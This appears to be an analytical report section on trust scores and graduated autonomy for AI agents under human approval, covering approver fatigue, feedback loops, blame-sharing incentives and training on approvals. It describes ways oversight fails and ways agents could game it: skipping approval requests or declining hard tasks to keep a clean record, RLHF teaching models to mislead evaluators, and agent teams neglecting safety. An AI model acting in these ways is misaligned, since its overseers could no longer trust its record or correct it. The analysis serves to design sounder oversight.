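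- If the company has a validated automatic quality scorer, a required share of the outputs reaches a minimum score.
- A person authorises the promotion.

The agent is demoted automatically when the correction rate exceeds a second limit, or when the system's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs exceeds a set maximum. To return, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja give no values for the limits.

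The system can count a correction only if somebody makes one, so a bad output that the approver misses is recorded the same way as a good one.

### A safety score capped by rejections

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud business, scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy, meaning whether the agent completes tasks correctly, counts for 25%. Safety counts for 20% and covers whether the agent respects boundaries and uses only permitted tools. Consistency and compliance with guardrails also count for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The total determines the agent's tier:

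| Tier | Score range | Score needed for promotion | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | none, all agents start here | read and list |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | also write, with human approval of high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | everything, with audits only afterwards |

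To be promoted, an agent must stay above the promotion score for the whole 50-action window, but it loses its tier as soon as its score drops below the tier's range. It also moves down immediately if the system detects an injected instruction or if the agent's safety score drops below a separate floor, whose value AWS does not give. Fifty actions is a short record, since the true failure rate could still be about 6% even if none of them fails.

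Human rejections limit the safety score:

highest possible safety score = 100 × (1 − rejection rate)

If people reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed 70. Suppose 30% of an agent's proposals really are bad, and it gets full marks on everything except safety:

| Checker | Rejection rate | Safety cap | Highest possible total | Highest tier it can be promoted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
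| Perfect | 30% | 70 | 94 | T3 |
| Strong (*d* = 89%) | 26.7% | 73.3 | 94.7 | T3 |
| Weak (*d* = 13.6%) | 4.1% | 95.9 | 99.2 | T4 |

The agent can earn full access only in the office with the weak checker. An agent this bad would probably lose points for accuracy too, but only if someone knows the right outcome for each task. People rarely know that for live work, such as answering customers' emails.

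The cap also penalises agents for their approvers' false rejections. If an approver rejects 14% of good proposals, as people did with the consequence display described earlier, a faultless agent's safety score can't exceed 86.

Consultants give companies similar advice. IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) suggests that, for an AI that rates suppliers' risk, people can review less once they agree with it at least 98% of the time and have made no serious corrections. In the running example, the weak checker agrees with 99.3% of the agent's proposals and the strong checker with 95.6%, so the same agent would meet the 98% threshold only with the weak checker.

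### How a tired approver promotes an agent

Suppose the office agent always makes 50 bad proposals per 1,000, and its approver's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as catch rates did within sessions in Anthropic's experiment.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Catch rate 17% | Catch rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 50 | 50 |
| Recorded rejections | 8.5 (0.85%) | 2.5 (0.25%) |
| Escaped errors | 41.5 (4.15%) | 47.5 (4.75%) |
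| AWS safety cap | 99.15 | 99.75 |

A manager who looks only at rejections would think the agent had cut its errors by 70%, although it now does slightly more harm. If the manager responds by giving the agent more autonomy, approvers see even fewer of its errors.

Weber and Taneja's first condition for promotion is especially easy to meet when the human starts catching fewer errors. With windows of 1,000 proposals and a steady 17% catch rate, the agent's correction rate would be lower than it was three windows earlier about 45% of the time, by chance alone. If the catch rate fell from 17% to 5% in between, this would happen about 95% of the time. An agent that already has no corrections would never be promoted under the formula as written, because its correction rate can't fall below zero.

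Ending approval at this point does little immediate damage because the approver was catching almost nothing. Escaped errors rise from 47.5 to 50, whereas with the strong checker they would have risen from 5.5 to 50. The larger problem is that the company stops looking for a better check, which could have prevented most of the harm, and may give the agent more powerful tools along with its new tier.

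Approvers may recover between sessions, so lax approvals would earn an agent a lasting promotion only if scrutiny also declined over a longer period. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such a decline in *Habituation at the Gate*, using 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. The reviews spanned about seven months and came from 400 reviewers who had each done at least 10. The reviewers asked for changes in 11.2% of their earliest reviews and 5.6% of their latest, while approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%.

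Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely reason for the rise in approvals. Reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review by the end, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Neither fact rules out better agents, since better code would also need fewer comments and win more approvals. Their statistical analysis linked the rise to a reviewer's experience rather than to the date, but the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time. A somewhat better argument is that people who reviewed several agents became more lenient towards Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points). However, all the agents received updates that year and may have improved together.

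Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. A company with only its review log would also lack one, and a trust score based on change requests would reward the agent whether or not its code was good.

Users can also give an agent more autonomy without any trust score. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience.

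### When approval ends

A mistaken promotion is hard to reverse because people can't reject proposals they never see. At L2 in Weber and Taneja's design, a correction depends on somebody noticing a problem after the agent has acted. Suppose the limit for demotion is a 2% correction rate and people notice one error in ten. The system would leave the agent at L2 until more than 20% of its actions were bad. If an update raised the agent's error rate from 5% to 10%, the recorded correction rate would rise only from 0.5% to 1%.

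At T4 in the AWS design, people audit actions afterwards but no longer approve them. AWS does not explain how the rejection cap works at T4. If the software treats the absence of rejections as a rejection rate of zero, the cap rises to 100.

The AWS system still scores each tool call for signs such as repeated attempts and unusual behaviour, and Weber and Taneja's system still monitors unfamiliar inputs. These checks could reveal a struggling agent, but they would probably miss a routine email containing the wrong customer's data.

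Hsu and colleagues would move an agent to a higher tier if its approvers accept by reflex. They would then test how well the agent hands work back to a person, including whether it does so at the right moments, how long the person takes to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A company can measure all of this without approvals, but it learns little about errors the agent makes when it doesn't ask for help.

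Claude Code can return from auto mode to manual approval even if no one has noticed harm. Anthropic says this happens after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, if the agent can't make progress. The trigger is sensible because the classifier's catch rate does not decline during a session. It is less clear that manual approval is safer, since human testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. A user who knows why the prompts have returned may read them more carefully, though.

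### After one visible failure

The loop can also reduce an agent's autonomy. Suppose one of the agent's emails discloses a customer's data, the customer complains, and the approver starts checking carefully. If the catch rate rises from 13.6% to 89%, rejections rise from 0.68% to 4.45% of proposals, and escaped errors fall from 43.2 to 5.5 per 1,000. With a 2% limit on rejections, the system now demotes the agent, even though its proposals haven't changed and fewer of its errors reach customers.

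Regaining autonomy also becomes harder for the agent. To stay under a 2% correction rate with the strict approver, it must keep bad proposals below 2.25% of its total, whereas the inattentive approver would have allowed up to 14.7%. If the failure has also made the approver reject 8% of good proposals, even an agent that makes no bad proposals would exceed the limit.

Part of this fall in the score is a useful correction. A rejection rate of 4.45% is much closer to the true error rate of 5% than the earlier 0.68% was, so the company shouldn't raise the score to offset the closer scrutiny. It should ask why it believed the earlier figure. The lower score is unfair to the agent only if it reflects false rejections or is compared with the scores of agents whose approvers are less strict.

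A demoted agent may also lose the chance to produce evidence in its favour. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) studies this problem, known as the hot stove effect. People avoid what has hurt them, so a mistaken bad impression lasts longer than a mistaken good one. Products with poor reviews, for example, get fewer buyers, and so fewer new reviews that might correct the old ones. The paper proves that the bias persists even if people only cut back on something instead of avoiding it.

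The AWS design is more exposed to this than Weber and Taneja's. An agent demoted to AWS's T1 can only read and list, so it can't show that it has learned to write safely. In Weber and Taneja's lower tiers, the agent keeps producing drafts for a person to review, which gives it a way to show that it has improved.

Mistaken good impressions of agents can last too. Someone who overrates a restaurant finds out by going back, but a company that overrates an agent uses it more and checks its work less, so the company may not discover the mistake for a long time.

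### Predictions that change their own data

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar loop in software that decides where to send police. Officers discover crime only where they patrol, and the software uses their discoveries to plan the next patrols. In a simple model with two districts and one officer, a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other. The officer ends up spending all the time in the district with the 11% rate. If the two rates are equal, the final division of patrols depends on the starting records and on chance.

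A company could create the same loop by dividing a reviewer's time between two agents according to how many errors the reviewer has found in each. If 4% of the first agent's actions and 5% of the second's are bad, the reviewer would eventually check only the second. Errors would then keep accumulating on the second agent's record, while the first agent's record would show no new ones because nobody was checking its actions.

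Reports from outside the loop help greatly. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the district with the 11% rate about 53.6% of the patrols, close to its 52.4% share of the crime, if crimes that residents report count as much as those that patrols find. Customer complaints could help in the same way with agents. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and a customer who never learns of a data leak can't complain about it.

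Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction for the incidents that officers discover. If officers spend 90% of their time in a district, the software should discard 90% of the incidents they find there. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, this brought the estimates close to the true rates, although they remained noisy. A company can get the same effect for agents by weighting the errors it finds. If it reviews a random 10% of an agent's actions and finds 4 errors, it should count them as 40. Weighting can't help if the company reviews none of the actions, and it doesn't correct for errors that a reviewer sees but fails to recognize.

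*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a general theory of performative predictions, which change the outcome when people act on them. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor for the data it produces, so that retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it predicts the data it produces at least as well as any other model would predict the data that other model would produce. A model can have one property without the other. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data, and if the measure of prediction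 error is smooth and strongly convex.

A trust score can be stable and still be wrong about the agent. Suppose approvers check harder after seeing more errors, so that each month's catch rate is 15 times the previous month's rejection rate. If 5% of proposals are bad and approvers rejected 1% of all proposals last month, they catch 15% of the bad ones this month and reject 0.75% of all proposals. Next month they reject 0.56%, and the rate keeps falling towards zero. At zero, the score correctly predicts that approvers will reject nothing, which makes it stable and even optimal as a predictor, but 5% of the proposals are still bad.

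If the catch rate were instead 25 times the previous rejection rate, approvers would eventually catch every error, and rejections would rise from 1% to 5%. The same agent would then have a poor record in one office and a perfect record in the other.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives other examples in which stability is "a vacuous guarantee of performance". The approval loop differs from the bank's because a higher interest rate causes defaults, whereas an inattentive approver changes only which errors the company records. Retraining the score on more approvals therefore can't make it accurate, and the company needs some other measure of how many proposals are bad.

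### Seeded checks and tests with known answers

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend that companies monitor reviewers' engagement and run periodic seeded checks. However, their conditions for promotion do not include the reviewer's catch rate.

Including the catch rate would remove the false improvement. If *f* is zero, the bad-proposal rate is the rejection rate divided by the catch rate. In the promotion example, 0.85% divided by 17% and 0.25% divided by 5% both give 5%. The same correction would return the AWS safety cap for the agent with 30% bad proposals to 70, even with the weak checker.

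The calculation is unreliable when the catch rate is very low. An approver who catches 5% of bad proposals has a 36% chance of missing every one of 20 seeded errors, and the company would then have to divide by an estimated catch rate of zero. A simpler rule would be to promote no agent until its approvers reach a minimum catch rate. Airports routinely use seeded errors, but neither Weber and Taneja nor AWS tested a trust score that depends on them.

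AWS instead tests the agent by mixing artificial requests into live traffic and checking whether it uses the expected tools in the expected order. It also tests each new version before release and blocks any that makes even one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test. Neither kind of test depends on the approver's attention, and the artificial requests can continue after approval ends, which makes them a better safeguard than the rejection cap. But an agent would have to pass 59 artificial requests in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than 5% of them. If they made up 1% of traffic, that would take 5,900 actions, far more than the 50 in the scoring window. AWS reports no results from using artificial requests.

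*AgentAudit* (2026) proposes a trust score whose cap depends on evaluations of the agent, not on human rejections. It combines ten component scores but limits the total to 30 if security, faithful use of tools or integrity of execution scores 29.9 or less. A tired approver can't raise this score, but its reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

### Separate scorers and proof of work

An automatic scorer can also catch errors that the approver misses. Suppose a company requires 98% of outputs to pass the scorer, and 5% of an agent's proposals are bad. A scorer that fails just over 40% of bad outputs and no good ones would hold the agent back, however inattentive its approver is. But Weber and Taneja's formula drops this requirement if the company has no validated scorer.

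A small pilot tested the scoring by having one language model write answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition and another grade them. The average grade was 0.957 after the system had learned the professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of generating answers. The pilot had no confidence intervals and did not test promotion or demotion. It also did not compare the grades with a person's judgement, which matters because Im found that a model's verdicts can be consistent and still wrong.

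In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) would base autonomy on independent proof that the work is finished, such as a test run after the last edit. In 45 sessions by one developer, the agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing code, and only 136 (42.2%) had a check between the last edit and the claim. They propose a target of 95% for the autonomy level at which several agents build on each other's work.

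This avoids relying on approvals, but their prototype detects only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so a failed test would count as proof. They have not built the part of the system that would grant or withdraw autonomy. The approach also suits code better than the office agent's emails, for which there may be no test to run.

### Human authorisation and automatic demotion

Requiring a person to authorise each promotion prevents the agent from promoting itself and makes clear who took the decision. It helps with the promotion loop only if that person sees something besides the rejection rate. In an example from IDC, an AI reports that staff changed only 15 of 1,240 invoice decisions and offers to handle routine ones alone. A manager can't tell from those numbers whether the staff read the other 1,225. Weber and Taneja did not test whether authorisation prevents mistaken promotions,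 and someone who approves promotions routinely may become as inattentive as the approvers.

Automatic demotion is useful because it doesn't wait for a busy manager, but it must also apply to actions that people have already approved. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trade waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. Each authorisation carries a version number, so the gateway can reject the trade as out of date. The system can also restore authority when the evidence improves, which could help an agent escape the lock-out loop.

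Shajari tested these rules in simulated trading scenarios, where the software narrowed and restored authority as designed. The tests don't show how well the software would detect a real agent's errors. Neither AWS nor Weber and Taneja report testing their demotion rules.

Demotion can work after approval ends only if someone keeps checking a random sample of the agent's actions. If a careful reviewer who catches 89% of errors checked 5% of an autonomous agent's actions, they would find about 2 errors for every 1,000 actions the agent took at its usual error rate, and about 4 if that rate doubled. The company would need a few thousand actions to notice the difference, but without the sample it might not notice at all.

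## How attribution rules change the behaviour of approvers and agents

When a company changes whose record an error counts against, it may also change how many errors occur. An approver who expects no blame has less reason to read proposals, and a vendor who expects none has less reason to improve the agent. Economists have studied this problem in teams and in accident law, and psychologists have tested whether people check automated advice more carefully when someone holds them responsible.

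### When careful checking pays

Suppose an approver can either check a proposal weakly, at no cost, or check it carefully. Careful checking pays for the approver if

blame share × *p* × gain in catch rate × harm > cost of checking

where the blame share is the fraction of the harm that the company charges to the approver. Suppose each bad action does $1,000 of harm, and careful checking costs $20 per proposal and raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 89%, a gain of 75.4 percentage points.

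| Bad-proposal rate *p* | Value of careful checking, full blame | Value of careful checking, half the blame |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $75.40 | $37.70 |
| 5% | $37.70 | $18.85 |
| 1% | $7.54 | $3.77 |

With the office agent (*p* = 5%), an approver who bears all the blame gains $37.70 by spending $20 on checking. An approver who bears half the blame gains only $18.85, which is less than the $20, and so does not check, although checking would save the company $17.70 per proposal after its cost. The approver needs to bear at least 53% of the blame for checking to be worth the $20.

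With an agent that makes bad proposals 1% of the time, careful checking isn't worth it to the approver even under full blame. The company would also lose by spending $20 to prevent $7.54 of harm, so the approver is right to stop checking carefully. But if a bad action did $10,000 of harm, checking would be worth $75.40 to the company, while an approver who could lose at most a $1,000 bonus would still have only $7.54 at stake. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, an overview of the economics of accident law, calls this the judgment-proof problem, in which people who can't pay for all the harm they cause take too little care. One remedy is to hold someone with control over them, such as an employer, liable for the harm.

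Unnoticed errors weaken the incentive in the same way. If the company traces only half of the errors the approver missed back to the approval, fully blaming the approver for those gives the same incentive as assigning half the blame for every missed error. Shavell's solution is to divide the penalty by the chance of being held liable, so the company would charge the approver $2,000 for each $1,000 error it traced.

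Real approvers don't calculate like this. The company usually pays for their time, so their own reasons to avoid checking are more likely to be boredom and a growing queue. The inequality is still a useful guide to whether a rule encourages them to check more or less.

### Why splitting the blame weakens both sides

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears part of the loss. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed why it is hard to avoid when several people produce one result. Each team member chooses how much effort to make, and pay can depend only on the team's output because nobody observes individual effort. If the members' pay always adds up to exactly that output, no rule for dividing it can make the best level of effort an equilibrium, in which no member gains by changing their own effort. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes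 on Holmstrom's article, states this theorem and fills in its proof.

The proof starts with one member reducing their effort slightly from the best level. The member saves about as much as the team loses, so to deter slacking, the member's pay must fall by about the whole loss. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay must fall by that much. With two members, total pay would have to fall by twice as much as the team lost.

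Suppose an earlier version of the office agent makes 100 bad proposals per 1,000, and its vendor can reduce this to 50 by spending $4 per proposal. The approver can still check carefully for $20. The cheapest arrangement is for both to take care, at a total cost of $29.50 per proposal, including $5.50 of remaining harm. But if the approver checks carefully, the vendor's improvement prevents only $5.50 of harm, so the vendor needs to bear at least 73% of the harm for the improvement to be worth $4. The approver needs to bear at least 53% for careful checking to be worth $20. These shares total 126%, so no fixed split gives both of them enough reason to take care.

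| Rule | Vendor improves the agent | Approver checks carefully | Total cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the vendor | yes | no | $47.20 |
| Charge the approver | no | yes | $31.00 |
| Split equally | only if the approver doesn't check | only if the vendor doesn't improve | $47.20 or $31.00 |
| Charge both in full | yes | yes | $29.50 |
| Charge the vendor unless the approver falls below a standard | yes | yes | $29.50 |

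The total includes the harm and the cost of preventing it, but not the charges, which only transfer money. In this example, charging the approver alone comes within $1.50 of the best result, but only if the approver responds by checking rather than rejecting everything.

Holmstrom proposes that an outsider, such as the company's owner, run a scheme in which the payments to team members don't add up to the value of their output. In Border's example, each member receives a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short, so everyone loses the bonus if one person slacks.

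Such a scheme would be awkward for approvals because harm depends partly on chance. With a careful vendor and a careful approver, an average of 5.5 errors per 1,000 proposals would escape, but about 47% of batches would have six or more. They would therefore miss a target of five, and lose the bonus, nearly half the time. If either expected the other to slack, trying to reach the target alone would also be pointless. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work when team members dislike risk, as most employees presumably do.

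Charging both sides in full also makes the total charge twice the harm. If the charges are real money, the company collects $2,000 for a $1,000 harm and profits from each error, so it has little reason to fix a confusing approval prompt. If the charges are only entries on two records, the company doesn't profit from errors, but both sides lose much of their incentive to avoid them.

### Setting a standard of care

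Courts have another way to make two parties careful, which is to ask whether each met a standard. In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care, a victim spends *y*, and an accident that does harm *h* has probability *p*(*x*,*y*). The aim is to minimise

*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*,*y*)*h*

If the injurer always pays, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. If the injurer pays unless the victim was negligent, both take the best level of care. The victim is careful to avoid bearing the loss, and the injurer is careful because a careful victim leaves the injurer liable. In the model, ordinary negligence and comparative negligence also lead both to take the best level of care if courts set the standards correctly.

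The last row of the table adapts this idea to approvals. The vendor pays for escaped errors unless the approver's catch rate is below 89%, in which case the approver pays. With the improved agent, falling short would cost the approver $43.20 per proposal, so spending $20 on checking is cheaper. The vendor then bears the remaining harm and has a reason to reduce it. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't apply here because the company measures the approver's care, for example with seeded errors, as well as the harm.

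The company has to know how much care is worthwhile. An 89% standard is sensible when 5% of proposals are bad, but when only 1% are bad, meeting it would require $20 of checking to prevent $7.54 of harm. The company should therefore revise the standard when the agent changes.

A company might prefer to charge an error to whoever could have prevented it at lower cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, find that this can leave both sides taking too little care. If neither knows the other's costs, neither can predict who will be charged. Each side's care also lowers the other's chance of being charged, but the side taking care isn't rewarded for this. An approver and a vendor often won't know each other's costs, since the vendor can't see how busy the approver is and the approver can't tell what a fix to the agent would cost.

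### Does accountability make people check?

The models assume that people respond to blame by taking more care. Experiments on automated advice support this only in part.

Automation bias can fall when people are responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, according to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), which summarises flight simulation research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick from 2000. The result did not clearly carry over to professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on them. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

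A later experiment gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but that holding them accountable removed the difference.

Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job applicants using a dashboard that contained deliberate errors. They told one group that it was legally responsible for the decision, warned another that the system could make mistakes, and gave a third only general information. The group told it was responsible reported feeling more responsible, but did not check significantly more than the third group. The group warned about mistakes did check more by some measures. In the first task, for example, its members opened an average of 15.2 pages of applicant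 details, compared with 8.3 in the third group.

The extra checking did not lead to better choices. All three groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 correct applicants out of five, so there was little room to improve.

Skitka also found, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, that teaching people about the typical errors they make with automation worked better than telling them to check. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that gave six wrong instructions, while their other instruments were always right. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, not a significant improvement. Those who also learned about the typical errors followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. The training also didn't reduce the other kind of error, failing to notice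 a problem when the aid gave no warning.

These experiments mostly tested the effect of telling people they were responsible, which has no consequences for someone who is careless. An attribution rule tied to pay or promotion might have a larger effect. But blaming people for the errors they miss may not be the best way to hold them accountable. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance improved when people were responsible for how they decided, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. A company could apply this by asking approvers to explain how they checked a few randomly chosen proposals, including ones that turned out fine.

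### Adding a second checker

Two people who each expect the other to catch mistakes may both check less. Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort in a team than they would alone. In Skitka's experiment, 48 pairs of students made as many errors as 48 students working alone. In each pair, however, one student flew the aircraft while the other had to solve arithmetic problems as well as check, so the checker was distracted.

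*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) examined the first and second inspectors separately. Participants searched noisy images for a rare letter, a task meant to resemble reading mammograms. When the second inspector could not see the first one's findings, neither made less effort than people working alone.

In another experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were always right until the last quarter of the session, when nine targets had no mark.

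| When marks were passed on | Seconds per image | Targets found out of the last nine |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Both inspectors together | 16.0 | 6.1 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, though not significantly less than people working alone. The pairs still found nearly twice as many of the last nine targets as one person. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people had other tasks to do at the same time, and second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less. Even then, pairs caught more defects than individuals.

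An approver nearly always comes after the agent, sees its work and usually has other things to do. Loafing was worst under these conditions. The results suggest that a second human approver is still worth having if they decide without seeing the first approver's answer. However, the company would have to pay for both people's time, and the second approver may have few errors left to find.

Teams of AI agents can also leave checking to one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. Meeting both goals was impossible, so they had to choose which to sacrifice. The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running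 on the same model.

The team's software caught far fewer cases with the three most capable Claude models tested. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles, so more capable models aren't always worse in teams.

Some teams required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work, a step similar to human approval, but this did not reliably close the gap. That was true whether the reviewer was the manager, another programmer or a dedicated agent, and whether or not the prompt asked for a safety review. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent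 in charge of the finished system's safety, with permission to change any file.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete system, noticed harm and tried to fix it less often. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. The evidence was weaker for news recommendations, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another language model identified the behaviours from transcripts, and the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap.

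The agents tended to stay within their assigned tasks. This isn't moral hazard in Holmstrom's sense, because they had no pay or reputation to protect. Holding each agent responsible for the team's errors might not change this behaviour, but giving one agent the job and the authority to check the whole system often did. Similarly, if a company's approvers each see one step of a longer task, it could put one person in charge of the whole task.

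### Rejecting to be safe

Approvers can avoid blame by rejecting any proposal that might go wrong instead of checking it. This defensive rejection resembles defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests to avoid lawsuits.

The inequality above leaves out this option. Suppose rejecting a good proposal costs the company $100 in lost work but only brings the approver complaints from colleagues, which are as bad for the approver as losing $10. Suppose also that the approver bears the full harm of any error they let through, and that careful checking never leads them to reject a good proposal.

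| Approver's choice (*p* = 5%) | Cost to the company per proposal | Cost to the approver per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Check weakly | $43.20 | $43.20 |
| Check carefully | $25.50 | $25.50 |
| Reject everything | $95.00 | $9.50 |

Rejecting everything is the cheapest choice for the approver but the most expensive for the company. Charging the approver more for escaped errors would make rejecting everything even more attractive, so the company has to charge for false rejections too. If the approver also bore the full $100 for each false rejection, careful checking would be the cheapest choice for both.

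Most approvers are more likely to reject proposals they are unsure about than to reject everything, because rejecting everything would make the agent useless and someone would notice. An approver who thinks a proposal has a 3% chance of being bad expects $30 of harm from approving it and $97 of lost work from rejecting it. The company would therefore want it approved, but the approver would lose only $9.70 by rejecting it.

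In Shavell's account of accident law, injurers may take excessive care if courts sometimes mistakenly find careful people negligent, and higher damages can make this worse. This is a reason to be cautious about doubling the charge when half of errors go unnoticed. An approver who fears blame for dangers that the screen never displayed may reject good proposals even after checking them properly.

The evidence on people who supervise machines is indirect. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that people using a system that performs much better than they do may interfere more than necessary and make the results worse. It also warns that managers and other observers may blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. An approver who expects this blame has a good reason to interfere. Approvers may also face some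 pressure not to interfere, since participants in the drug-dose experiments judged physicians who overrode the AI more harshly than those who followed it.

### Asking too often or too seldom

An agent's record can affect its behaviour through training or through its vendor, who decides when the agent must ask for approval. If approval moves all the blame to the approver, the vendor gains by making the agent ask about everything, because each extra prompt protects the vendor if something goes wrong and has no downside for it.

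Suppose the vendor adds 1,000 harmless requests, such as opening a file, to the office agent's usual 1,000 proposals, and the approver can't tell which ones matter without checking. There are still 50 bad proposals, but *p* falls from 5% to 2.5%. Careful checking is now worth only $18.85 per proposal, even to an approver who bears all the blame, and it costs $20, so the approver stops checking carefully. Escaped errors rise from 5.5 to 43.2. This estimate leaves out fatigue, which would probably lower the catch rate further, as it seemed to in long Claude Code sessions.

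The agent's record also looks better, because its share of bad proposals has halved. A company can prevent this by counting bad proposals per completed task or by excluding harmless requests from the total.

Shavell describes a general version of the problem. Negligence rules control how carefully people do something, but not how often they do it. A driver who is always careful doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, and so drives too much. A vendor whose agent always asks for approval properly could likewise let it ask too often, because somebody else pays for the approver's attention.

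One solution is to charge the vendor $20 for each prompt, the cost of checking it, and also for any harm that still occurs. With a careful approver, asking about an action prevents 89% of its expected harm. If an action could do $1,000 of harm, the vendor would then have the agent ask only when the chance of that harm is at least 2.2%, which is also what the company would want. For an action that could do $100,000 of harm, the threshold would be about 0.02%.

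Counting rejected proposals against the agent creates the opposite danger. Suppose people notice only one in ten of the harmful actions an agent takes without asking. With the strong checker, a harmful action has about a 90% chance of going on the agent's record if the agent asks first, but only a 10% chance if it doesn't. Training or design choices that aim for a clean record would favour not asking.

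A serious objection to keeping a separate record of all the agent's bad proposals is that it penalises the agent for asking about the actions that most need approval. The company can safely base rewards on this record only if the agent can't bypass the approver, or if the company reliably detects unapproved harmful actions and penalises them much more heavily than rejected proposals. Blocking unapproved actions is simpler than penalising them. For example, if the software won't send a payment without approval, the agent can't improve its record by skipping the request.

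An agent can also stop proposing difficult work. Suppose 200 of the office agent's 1,000 proposals are complicated refunds, and these contain 35 of its 50 bad proposals. If the agent stops proposing these refunds, *p* falls from 5% to 1.9%, but the company loses 165 good refunds. The company should therefore also record how many tasks the agent declines.

### Training on approvals

Approvals can shape an agent more directly if its developer uses them as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for each approved proposal and 0 for each rejected one, its average reward is its approval rate. The agent can raise this rate by making fewer bad proposals or by making its bad proposals harder to recognise. With the weak checker and no false rejections,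 both changes can have exactly the same reward:

| Change to the agent | Approval rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 43.2 |
| Half as many bad proposals | 99.66% | 21.6 |
| As many bad proposals, but approvers catch half as many | 99.66% | 46.6 |

Training can favour dangerous proposals over safe ones. Suppose approvers reject 15% of safe proposals, because they look slow or complicated, but only 13.6% of dangerous shortcuts. The shortcuts then earn a higher average reward.

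Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that ordinary training can teach a model to mislead the people who judge its answers, without any intention to deceive. They had people judge a model's answers to questions and programming problems, usually within three to ten minutes, and checked their judgements against the correct answers. RLHF made the model better at convincing people that it was right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

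Training the model led its evaluators to catch a smaller share of its errors. The experiment used older models, and its evaluators judged answers, whereas an approver judges actions. An action may be easier to judge when its effect is obvious, such as deleting a folder, but approvers tend to have much less than three minutes to decide.

A developer might instead collect approved actions and train the agent to imitate them. In the running example, 4.35% of the actions approved by the weak checker are harmful, compared with 0.58% of those approved by the strong one. An agent trained on the weak checker's approvals would therefore learn from a set with more than seven times the proportion of harmful examples.

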